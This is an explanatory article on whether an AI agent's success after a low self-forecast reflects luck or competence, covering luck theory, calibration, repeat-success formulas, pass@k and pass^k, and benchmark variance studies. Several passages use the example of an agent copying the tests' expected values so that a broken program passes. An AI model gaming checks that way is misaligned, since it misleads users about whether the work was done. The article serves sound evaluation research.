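# Distinguishing lucky from competent success in AI agents

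## What counts as luck and what counts as competence

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, divides such a system into the model and the harness, which is the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools, tracks its state and runs the loop. When an agent completes a task, the people who rely on it want to know whether it would do so again. This is less obvious when the agent had estimated a low chance of success.

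Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program that gives times an hour off on days when the clocks change. Before the agent starts, the user asks how likely it is to succeed, and it answers 10%. It reads some files, edits two of them, runs the program and stops. The user's tests all pass.

One attempt like this, from instruction to graded result, is a run. The grader here is the tests, but it could also be a script or a judge. The run record is the saved sequence of the agent's actions, tool outputs and messages. The 10% is a self-forecast. The AI company Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a run record a "transcript", and advises several trials per task because model outputs vary from one to the next. Because of that variation, the agent has a success probability on the task, which is the share of runs it would pass if someone ran the same agent on the same task indefinitely. Nobody observes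 this number directly, and with only one pass and one stated 10%, the user can't rule out a success probability of 0.05 or 0.95.

### Two questions about one pass

Whether a success would recur and whether it came from doing the work are largely separate questions, as four versions of the clock-change bug show.

| | The pass came from the intended work | The pass came some other way |
|---|---|---|
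| **It would usually recur** | Competent success: the agent traces the fault to the clock-change rule and repairs it, in nine runs out of ten | Stable unearned success: the agent makes the program return exactly the values the tests expect, in nearly every run |
| **It would probably not recur** | Lucky success by a sound method: the agent makes the same repair, but finds the faulty file in only one run out of ten | Lucky and unearned success: the agent misreads the fault, and its edit happens to satisfy the tests |

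An agent that copies the tests' expected values into its program passes reliably, and running it a hundred more times would only improve its record, even though the program is still broken. An agent that finds the right file one time in ten deserves some credit for the real work it did when it succeeded, but a user who gives it the same bug tomorrow should expect it to fail.

Competent success must also survive small changes. If the user tests the program on different dates, the repair still works but the copied values fail. "Usually" and "probably not" leave a gap between them, so an agent that passes half its runs has neither a lucky nor a competent success by these definitions, and its pass rate is more useful to report than either label.

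Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a run that failed the evaluation as written even though the agent had found a better solution for the user. Someone may have to read the run record to judge how reliable a grader's mark is as evidence about the work.

### Improbable, or easily otherwise

*Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment* (Pritchard, 2020) defends a modal account of luck, meaning one based on how things could have gone, whereas the everyday view equates luck with improbability. On the modal account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close possible worlds, which are worlds much like ours where the event's initial conditions are relevantly similar. A lottery win is lucky because the same draw with the same ticket could easily have gone otherwise, but this morning's sunrise is not. Luck also comes in degrees. For example, a person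 is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by inches than if it misses by a few feet.

An improbable success is usually one that could easily have been a failure, but a probable success can also come close to failure. An essay on risk in The Philosophers' Magazine gives examples, including Alex Honnold's climb up the rock face of El Capitan without ropes. Given his skill, he was unlikely to die, yet one misplaced foot would have killed him. Similarly, an agent might pass 95 runs in 100 but always work on the only copy of the user's data, where a single mistyped command would be fatal. Its pass rate doesn't measure how thin that margin is. Another agent with the same pass rate might work on a backup and have room for several mistakes.

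Some philosophers doubt that the modal account adds much to a probabilistic one. They argue that closeness only determines which possible worlds to consider, and that the verdict then depends on the share of those worlds in which the event happens, which is itself a probability. This dispute matters less for agents than it might seem, because an evaluator can rerun the identical task to estimate the share of passes and alter it slightly to test how small a change makes the agent fail.

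A more awkward objection is that people can reasonably disagree about what to hold fixed. Pritchard's definition, quoted in *On luck and modality*, keeps the relevant initial conditions the same across worlds, and it may be unclear which conditions are relevant. If an evaluator fixes everything in the coding case, including the random numbers that select the model's words and the timing of its tools, the run repeats and no pass is ever lucky. If the evaluator fixes only "a bug about dates", the pass rate describes a whole family of tasks. Success probability, as defined above, follows one convention, which fixes the model, harness and task and lets everything else vary. Two evaluators who choose different conventions can disagree about whether a pass was lucky without either being wrong.

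Whether a success counts as lucky also depends on the point in the run from which its probability is measured. Pritchard distinguishes luck in having one's evidence from luck in being right, given how one formed the belief. A woman who happens to be standing outside a door at the right moment and clearly overhears a conversation is lucky to have the evidence, but Pritchard still counts what she learns as knowledge. Someone who mistakes a sheep-shaped object for a sheep, and is right that there is a sheep in the field only because a real one is hidden behind the object, has a true belief but not knowledge. The coding agent that misreads the fault and makes a passing edit by chance resembles the sheep-spotter. The agent that opens the right file by chance and then repairs it easily is closer to the eavesdropper. Its success probability might be 0.1 measured from the instruction and 0.95 measured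 from the moment it opens the file, so the pass was lucky but the repair was not.

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a success was lucky. Pritchard points out that a lottery draw of 1-2-3-4-5-6 feels far luckier than 23-41-5-8-16-32, though the two are equally lucky. A pass also feels lucky when the agent gave itself a 10% chance, but on the modal account its luckiness depends on how the agent's other runs would have gone, not on the forecast. *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck* (2015) argues instead that the probability that matters for luck is relative to what someone knows. A success could then be lucky relative to a badly informed forecast even if the agent would pass nine runs in ten. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it doesn't much help a user decide whether to give the agent the next bug.

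### Success because of skill

*Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) examines where a success came from by grading an archer's shot in three respects. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit but not apt, as when a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's good shot off course and a second gust blows it back on to the bull's-eye. For an agent, the equivalent would be a correct repair that a careless later command wipes out and an automatic backup happens to restore. The run record shows good work and the tests pass, but the pass depends heavily on the backup. An evaluator who finds good work in a record therefore still has to check that the pass came from it.

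We can ask whether an agent's pass was apt without deciding whether the agent has a mind or motives. Sosa allows that bridges, thermostats and hearts perform well or badly, and he would credit a bridge for withstanding a storm if its good performance came in the right way from its state and constitution.

Aptness does not require that the success would recur. Sosa says a shot can be apt no matter how fragile the archer's competence or the conditions for exercising it were at that moment. In his example, a hunter who has been drinking shoots in stormy weather. The hunter happens to be just sober enough and the wind happens to drop, so the shot is apt. Under Pritchard's test, the same hit would presumably be lucky, since the wind keeps blowing in plenty of close worlds. Both verdicts seem right, because Pritchard's account concerns whether a success would recur and Sosa's concerns whether it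 came from skill. Competent success, as defined here, requires both skill and recurrence.

Sosa counts a poor tennis player's blazing ace as a lesser shot than a champion's because it is a wild exception. It is unclear, though, how often an agent must repair bugs of this kind before one repair manifests competence and stops being an exception. A review of Sosa's later book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his formula that an achievement reaches its end "sufficiently through competence". "Sufficiently" doesn't specify a number, so an evaluator has to choose a threshold and state it.

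Sosa's hunter can choose whether to shoot, whereas an archer in a competition must shoot when the turn comes. Sosa grades this choice separately and calls a shot meta-apt if the hunter chose it well, with a sound judgment of the risk. A well-chosen shot can still miss, and a shot can be apt even if it was foolish to take. An agent working through a fixed set of test tasks is like the competitor, because it has to attempt every task. An agent that may hand a task back to its user is like the hunter, and it can use its self-forecast to judge whether to attempt the task. If the coding agent's 10% forecast was far too low, it judged its chances badly, but it may still be excellent at the task itself.

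### Capacity and its expression

Linguists use "competence" in a sense that does not imply reliability. Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, which suggests that they lack motor control rather than an understanding of gravity. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them sign language, and he still did not acquire its syntax.

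Agents face the same kind of obstacles, such as a time limit, a missing tool or a required answer format. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires, but whose assigned probabilities show the relevant capacity. One failure therefore does not disprove a capacity, and they add that one success does not prove it. This is partly because, as Firestone notes, two systems can perform alike for different underlying reasons, as happened with the copied test values.

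The two senses of "competence" are easy to confuse. In Chomsky's sense, an agent could be competent to repair the clock-change bug and still pass only one run in ten because its harness cuts most runs off too early. That pass would not be a competent success, because a competent success has to be repeatable. "Capacity" is the safer word for what the system could do if nothing got in the way. Success probability describes the model and the harness together on one task, so a longer time limit could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 without any change to the model.

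### Grading the forecasts

One run is not enough to grade an agent's forecast of its own success. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a pass after a 10% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. With many forecasts, evaluators can measure two separate properties.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Suppose an agent gives itself a 10% chance of passing each of 20 tasks. Its forecasts are calibrated if it passes two, but badly underconfident if it passes twelve. Researchers more often find that agents are overconfident.

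Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. Suppose an agent passes two tasks on which it had forecast a 40% and a 20% chance of success, and fails two on which it had forecast 30% and 10%. There are four ways to pair a pass with a failure, and the pass has the higher forecast in all but one (20% against 30%). The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the fraction of pairs in which the pass has the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. Here it is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

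An agent can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and the reverse. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks. If it forecasts 30%, its base rate of success, before every task, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, because the forecasts contain no information about which tasks it will pass. If it instead forecasts 3% before each pass and 2% before each failure, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who took the percentages literally would badly underrate it.

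Even when an agent is well calibrated, a low forecast doesn't show whether the success that followed was lucky. The agent that stated 10% on 20 tasks and passed two may have had a success probability of 0.1 on every task, in which case both passes were lucky. Or its probability may have been 1 on those two tasks and 0 on the other eighteen, in which case it would pass those two every time. The forecasts and results are the same either way, but more runs on the same tasks would tell the two cases apart. Evaluators summarise such runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

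## What one success after a low forecast can and cannot show

The coding agent forecast a 10% chance of fixing the clock-change bug, and then it passed. Suppose its forecasts have a good record, so the user trusts the 10% figure. The chance that it would pass the same task again could still be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how much its probability of success varies among tasks with a 10% forecast.

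### The chance that a first success repeats

Let p be the agent's success probability on a task with a 10% forecast. Across all such tasks, p has an average, m, and a variance, v, the average squared distance between p and m. Assume for now that runs on the same task are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next.

If someone picks a task at random from this group and runs the agent once, it passes with probability m. On a task with success probability p, it passes two runs out of two with probability p². The average of p² over the group is m² + v, since a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing the chance of two passes by the chance of a first pass gives the chance that a first success repeats:

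(m² + v) / m = m + v/m

If the forecasts are calibrated, the mean success probability m is 0.10, but its variance v across tasks can still be anything from 0 to m(1 − m), or 0.09. If v is 0, the agent has a 10% chance of passing each task, so after one success it has a 10% chance of passing the same task again. If v is 0.09, the agent always passes a tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest, so after one success it is certain to pass the same task again.

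Real groups of tasks probably lie between these extremes. Researchers often describe them with the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one to a model's success probabilities across problems, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) centres one on a predicted success probability to forecast the results of repeated attempts. A beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5 has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.015. About half the tasks have a success probability below 0.05, and only one or two in a hundred have one above 0.5. After one success on a task, the chance of succeeding again on that task is 0.10 + 0.015/0.10, or 25%.

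*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses coins to explain why a calibrated forecast doesn't determine this spread. A forecaster might give heads a 50% chance because the coin is fair, or because the forecaster can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Both forecasts are calibrated, since calibration only requires a forecast to match the average over the cases the forecaster lumps together. The paper measures the hidden variance as the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much seeing it once raises the probability of seeing it again. Rearranging that definition gives the repeat formula.

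A forecaster could in principle report more than one number. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends calibration to forecasters that predict a mixture of cases, which are calibrated if that mixture then appears. An agent could forecast, for example, a one-in-ten chance that the bug is of a kind it always fixes. The extra detail is unnecessary for some decisions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the source of uncertainty, whether chance or lack of knowledge, may be irrelevant to an agent forced to decide. A user deciding whether to let the agent try the bug once needs only the 10% chance of success, but a user deciding after a pass whether to rely on the agent for the same job every week also needs to know v.

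### Variation between runs and variation between tasks

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a model with three levels. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a simulated shop. An instance is one task within a scenario, and a sample is one run on that task. Each task has its own success probability, and each run is like tossing a coin with that bias.

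In one example, a user draws one task three-quarters of the time and another task one-quarter of the time. The agent passes 20% of its runs on the first and 80% on the second. Its overall pass rate is 35%, which describes neither task well. By the repeat formula, an agent that succeeds once will succeed again on the same task about 54% of the time, because more than half of all passes come from the task with the 80% rate. These numbers depend on both the mix of tasks and the agent.

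If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the law of total variance splits the variance of a single result into two parts. The first is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. The second is v, which measures how much p varies among tasks. The two parts always add up to m(1 − m), so groups of tasks with the same pass rate have the same total variance and can differ only in how it is split.

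| Tasks with a calibrated 10% forecast | Variance between runs | Variance between tasks (v) | Chance that a first success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes every task one time in ten | 0.090 | 0 | 10% |
| Success probabilities follow the beta distribution above | 0.075 | 0.015 | 25% |
| Success probability is 0.9 on one task in 17 and 0.05 on the rest | 0.050 | 0.040 | 50% |
| The agent always passes one task in ten and never the others | 0 | 0.090 | 100% |

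Very small differences can cause the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents repeatedly on software bugs, sometimes at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. The runs still diverged because calculation on real hardware is not perfectly repeatable. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same in both runs. At the 94th, the model began a plan to "search for" the class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched one file and put the method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

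Two runs on a given task can be independent and still be informative about each other. If the user knew p, a first pass would not change the odds for the second run. But the user doesn't know p, and the same p governs both runs, so a first pass suggests that p is high. Milletarì and Kundu show that the covariance between two runs on a randomly chosen task equals v, so one success is no evidence about the next run when v is zero.

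### Estimating the spread

One run per task can't reveal v, however many tasks there are. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves a version of this for predictive models in general, showing that a model can learn only the total uncertainty from one outcome per case. Two outcomes per case are enough to separate that total into its parts, at least on average over a group.

*ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents that operate computer interfaces. In one setting, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5% of them each time. The second run revealed that 17.3% of the tasks had changed result, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass. About 84% of the tasks passed in the first run were passed again in the second.

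Agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran four models eight times on each of 25 simulated banking tasks that involve conversation with an employee. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 both passed 36.5% of their runs, but the published figures for two passes in a row imply that a success repeats about 56% of the time for Gemini and 44% for Grok. GPT-6.1 Sol passed slightly more runs, 42.5%, and its successes repeat about 85% of the time. Sol never passed 11 of the tasks and always passed five, whereas Grok passed 22 tasks at least once and none of them every time. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 tasks, but a single pass by Sol is clearly better evidence that it will pass the same task again than a single pass by Grok.

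Agents that usually fail can also have high repeat rates. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning, calculation and tool use. GPT-4o with web search passed 6.6% of its runs on the 26 hardest questions, with a v of 0.019, so a first success would repeat about 35% of the time. Qwen3-235b passed 13% of its runs on a sample of 50 GAIA questions of mixed difficulty, with a v of 0.085, so its repeat chance is just under 80%. The paper reports v as a share of the total variance, called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The repeat chance is m + ICC × (1 − m), where m is the pass rate, so the ICC is the fraction of the gap between m and 100% that one success closes.

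However, these figures come from whole benchmarks, and the user of the coding agent needs v for just the tasks with a 10% forecast. If the agent's forecasts discriminate well, tasks with the same forecast have similar success probabilities, so the variance among them is smaller. If every forecast equaled p, a success after a 10% forecast would repeat only 10% of the time. So the closer the forecasts are to the agent's actual chance on each task, the more likely it is that a pass after a low forecast was lucky. How well real agents' forecasts discriminate has to be measured.

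An evaluator who estimates m and v should also avoid counting repeated runs as new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average pass rate, but accounting for the grouping into tasks raises it to 0.073. More runs on the same 20 tasks reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between runs.

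### The clock-change repair under Bayes' rule

The user can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much one pass should raise their confidence that the agent is competent. Suppose the agent's success probability on the clock-change bug is either 0.9, so a pass would usually recur, or 0.05, so a pass would be lucky.

If the user believes the 10% forecast, that implies a prior probability of competence, x. The overall chance of a pass is 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x), and setting this equal to 0.10 gives an x of about 6%, or odds of 1 to 16. A pass is 18 times as likely with a success probability of 0.9 as with one of 0.05, so one pass raises the odds to 18 to 16. The probability of competence is now about 53%, and the chance that the next run passes is 50%, as in the third row of the table above.

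At the other extreme, the forecast carries no information, perhaps because the agent gives the same 10% before every task. The user should then ignore it and start from the base rate. A realistic base rate comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 passed 27% of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software. If the overall chance of a pass is 0.27, the prior probability of competence is about 26%, and the same single pass raises it to about 86%.

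| Probability of competence | Before any run | After one pass | After two passes | After one pass and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user believes the 10% forecast | 6% | 53% | 95% | 11% |
| The user ignores it and uses a 27% base rate | 26% | 86% | 99% | 40% |

A failure divides the odds by 9.5, so a pass followed by a failure leaves the user only a little more confident than before the two runs. A second run is most useful to the user who believes the forecast, because it moves that user's probability from 53% to either 95% or 11%.

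The pass is better evidence of competence when the low forecast is worthless than when it is trustworthy. A trustworthy low forecast means that the agent rarely passes tasks like this one, which makes competence unlikely from the start. If the forecast is worthless, the user relies instead on the base rate, which is higher. Many cases will fall between the two. If past records show that the agent passes 18% of the tasks for which it forecasts 10%, the user should use 18% as m. One pass then makes competence about 76% probable.

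The result depends heavily on the choice of 0.05 for the lucky case. For a user who believes the forecast, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the probability of competence after one pass from 53% to 91%, and replacing it with 0.08 lowers it to 22%. Each choice implies a different spread of success probabilities around the same 10%, and so a different value for the missing v.

The two hypotheses also leave out the success rates between them. Under the beta distribution above, which has the same mean, a first pass raises the chance of another to 25% and a second raises it only to 36%, compared with 86% after two passes under the two hypotheses. A user who doesn't know which description fits the agent's tasks shouldn't rely heavily on either figure after two runs. The number of runs needed depends on how finely the user needs to distinguish the possibilities.

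One pass establishes that the agent can pass the task, provided the grader scored it correctly. In that case, anyone who took the low forecast to mean that the agent could not pass the task was wrong.

### Successes picked out after the fact

Suppose the agent runs once on each of 1,000 tasks for which it forecasts 10%, and passes 100 of them. Its pass rate on those 100 tasks is 100% because they were selected for passing. If someone reruns them, about 10, 25, 50 or 100 will pass again, matching the four rows of the first table in order. In the beta case, the pass rate on these tasks falls to about 25%, although the agent's ability hasn't changed. Rerunning the 900 failures would produce about 75 passes, so the total would again be about 100. The rate falls because the first 100 passes included many lucky runs, which a rerun usually wouldn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the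 mean.

The same effect occurs wherever people choose the best of several noisy results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines it in language model rankings. The paper traces the idea to 1971 work by Capen and colleagues on oil lease auctions, where it got the name "winner's curse", and to a formal treatment by Smith and Winkler in 2006. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the usual measure as the gap between the estimate for the selected option and its true average. For a task chosen because its only run passed, the estimate is 100%, so in the beta case the gap is 75 percentage points.

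Selection can even reverse the sign of a result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with random error that has a standard deviation of e. The error averages zero across all measurements, but about 1.53e across those that show an improvement and so lead someone to accept the change. In those measurements, the harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of about half of e.

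The repeat formula allows for choosing a task because its single run passed, but not for hidden retries. Suppose someone ran the agent ten times on the clock-change bug and reported only that it had passed. An agent with a success probability of 0.05 passes at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time. The report is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely from a competent agent as from a lucky one, compared with 18 times for a single run. For a user who believes the 10% forecast, the probability of competence rises from 6% to about 13%, rather than to 53%. A user needs to know how many attempts preceded a surprising pass before drawing any conclusion from it.

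If an agent's forecasts contain random error, the lowest of many forecasts is probably too low, and the agent is likely to do better on that task than it predicted. Someone who searches a large collection of runs for the pass with the lowest forecast will therefore find a run that was probably lucky and a forecast that was probably too low.

### The assumptions behind these figures

All of these calculations assume that runs on the same task are independent, which takes some engineering to ensure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) test agents on simulated business tasks. Their software resets the task to its starting state and opens a separate tool session for every attempt, so that attempts don't share database rows, cached data or side effects. In the clock-change case, an evaluator who forgot to restore the program would give the second run a program that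 the first had already fixed, so the second run would pass without providing any evidence about the agent.

The agent must also stay the same between runs. If the provider updates the model, or the agent reads notes from its first attempt before starting the second, the two runs have different success probabilities. The notes may well make the agent more useful, but they also make the second result weaker evidence about whether the first was lucky.

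Finally, the grader has to be correct, and small error rates matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed runs. If the agent really succeeds 10% of the time, about 15% of its passes are false. If it really succeeds 1% of the time, about two-thirds are false. Two AI judges in Rupawalla's study agreed about 98% of the time on whether a run was a full pass, but Rupawalla cautions that such agreement doesn't establish that a grade is correct.

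Rerunning the task helps expose random errors of this kind, because they seldom recur. A systematic error recurs every time. If the agent had only copied the tests' expected values, updating by Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the 0.9 hypothesis as much as it would after a real repair.

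## Running the same task again

The user restores the faulty program and runs the coding agent on it ten more times, each time from a fresh start. The agent passes three times. That suggests a success probability of about 30% on the clock-change bug, so the first pass was probably lucky, although the 10% forecast may have been too low. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, however. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which includes the forecast but also probabilities above 50%.

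### pass@k and pass^k

The usefulness of an agent with a 30% success rate depends on how much harm its failures do. If the tests catch every bad repair, the user can rerun the agent until a repair passes, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If every failure does damage, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. On a task with a known success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

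When p is unknown, an evaluator can estimate both from c successes in n runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas cover every group of k runs that the evaluator could have drawn from the n. The user's ten runs form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain two failures and the other 24 contain at least one pass, so pass@2 is 24/45. Only three pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 3/45.

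| Three passes in ten runs | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 30% | 30% |
| k = 2 | 53% | 6.7% |
| k = 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| k = 5 | 92% | 0% |

The table's 6.7% for two runs is lower than the 9% from putting 0.3 straight into p^k. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, this shortcut draws runs with replacement, so it can pair a pass with itself. Nine of the 100 ordered pairs consist of two passes, but three of those nine are a single run counted twice. Removing all ten self-pairings leaves six pairs of passes out of 90, or 6.7%. The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average and underestimates pass@k.

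The formulas are unbiased, meaning they give the right answer on average over many repetitions of the exercise, but their estimate for a single task can be misleading. With only three passes, the estimate of pass^5 is zero because no group of five runs can be all passes. But an agent with a success probability of 0.3 would pass every run in about one of every 400 sets of five.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the pass@k formula to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. Kulal and colleagues had used the metric in 2019, but they generated only k programs per problem, which can make the score very noisy, while Chen and colleagues generated 200. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

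A high pass@k is weak evidence that a given success would recur. On three of the example problems, a single program from Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formulas above, pass@100 is practically 100% for the first two problems and still 39% for the third. But pass^5 is 59% for the first problem, about 0.01% for the second and effectively zero for the third.

pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the run that succeeded. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests picked out a working program from a hundred. When the researchers had to pick one without the tests, by the average probability that the model had assigned to its words, the figure fell to 44.5%.

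Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to be consistent. Their agents handle shop orders and flight bookings for a customer played by another language model. GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because its successes were concentrated on tasks that it passed nearly every time.

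Newer models show the same gap. In *E-Bench* (2026), agents have to make exact changes to the data in software products and get no partial credit. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, passed 73.8% of single runs. It passed at least one of three runs on 87.6% of tasks (pass@3) and all three on 58.8% (pass^3), so its results were mixed on about 29% of tasks. After passing a task once, it would pass two more runs of the same task about 80% of the time.

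Training can raise pass^k while barely changing pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The average pass rate on banking support tasks rose from 48% to 62%. Across all tasks, pass@20 stayed almost the same, while pass^k improved more clearly. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do occasionally, without adding many new ones.

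### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested how much luck affects ordinary coding evaluations, which usually run each task once. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Each combination produced ten complete benchmark scores, and an evaluator might have published any of them as the result. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in a harness called R2E-Gym. By the paper's calculation, an evaluator typically needs about nine complete runs of each agent to detect a real two-point difference between two agents, and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

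These benchmark scores are much steadier than the results on individual tasks, because tasks that change from fail to pass offset others that change from pass to fail. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, which is roughly what one would expect with 500 tasks if any two runs disagreed on a little over a fifth of them.

DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, passed 34.4% of its runs in R2E-Gym. Its pass@5 (the chance of at least one pass in five runs) was 52.9% and its pass^5 (the chance of five passes in five runs) was 15.5%, so on about 37% of the tasks, a set of five runs would include both passes and failures. If it passed a task once, it would pass all of the next four runs about 45% of the time.

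The harness made a large difference. Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of its runs in a minimal harness the researchers wrote, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. In the minimal harness, a first pass would be followed by four more passes about 77% of the time.

Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B's scores in R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, the setting also cut the pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. So an evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to remove luck from the result may still get a result that depends on luck, and may measure a weaker agent than the one people use.

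### How early differences grow

Runs of the same agent on the same task diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, the median first differing token was the 5th at the model's usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first difference always came within the first 1% of the run record.

A language model calculates the probabilities for its next word from all the text before it, so one different word changes the probabilities for every later word. The change is often trivial, but it becomes serious when the new wording leads to a different tool call, because the agent then reads different files and plans its next step from different information. This happened in the Django case described earlier.

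Suppose the coding agent starts on the clock-change bug by searching for either "time zone" or "date format". A search for "time zone" leads to the right file, and the agent then passes 90% of its runs. A search for "date format" leads elsewhere, and the agent passes only 5%. If it searches for "time zone" in three runs out of ten, it passes about 30% overall. The user could raise the success probability to about 90% by naming the file in the instruction.

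Two passing runs also diverge within the first few words, so an early difference doesn't by itself explain a failure. Presumably a reliable agent reaches the right file from several starting points, or notices a bad start and goes back. Bjarnason and colleagues expect small differences to grow more on longer tasks, but they didn't compare tasks by length.

### Randomness, unclear instructions and varying plans

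An agent may also pass only some of its runs because the instruction is unclear. If the clock-change report doesn't say whether the stored times or only the displayed times are wrong, the agent has to guess, and it passes when its guess matches the tests. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tries to separate this cause from randomness and from changes of plan. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, one strong agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

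To test the effect of random word choice, they ran three smaller models at temperature 0 and kept other requests on the same server from affecting the calculations. OpenCUA's pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS-1.5's from 15.2% to 20.5%, but Qwen's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still passed far fewer tasks three times in a row than once, so random word choice can't be the whole explanation. The desktop can also vary between runs, and cosmetic changes to it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

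The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. Next, they gave the agents plans drawn from earlier runs, including what had worked and what had gone wrong, and refined those plans over two rounds.

| pass^3 on OSWorld | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified instructions and refined plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 66% |
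| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 42% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, GPT-5 the most. For GPT-5, 48 more tasks went from unreliable to reliable than the reverse. So in some of the runs that had looked unlucky, the agent had interpreted a vague request reasonably. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers took the clarifications from the grader's script. They tried to leave out anything that would make a task trivial, but an ordinary user can't consult such a script and may not know in advance which detail will matter.

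The evidence on plans is more mixed. GPT-5 kept improving, but Claude became less consistent after the first round and only partly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans rested on incomplete feedback because it often worked through code, and their automatic reviewer had trouble detecting the code's effects on the desktop. The reviewer was also given the true outcomes of earlier runs. Without that information, an agent could copy a bad plan.

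In another test, an agent could retry up to five times after a failure. When told only that it had failed, GPT-5 reached a pass^3 of 56%, slightly below its 58% for a single attempt with clear instructions. When a simulated user explained the mismatch, its pass^3 rose to 63%. Kimi gained more from retries, reaching 50% without an explanation and 63% with one. Users with an unreliable agent may want to check their instructions before paying for more attempts, though this won't help every model equally.

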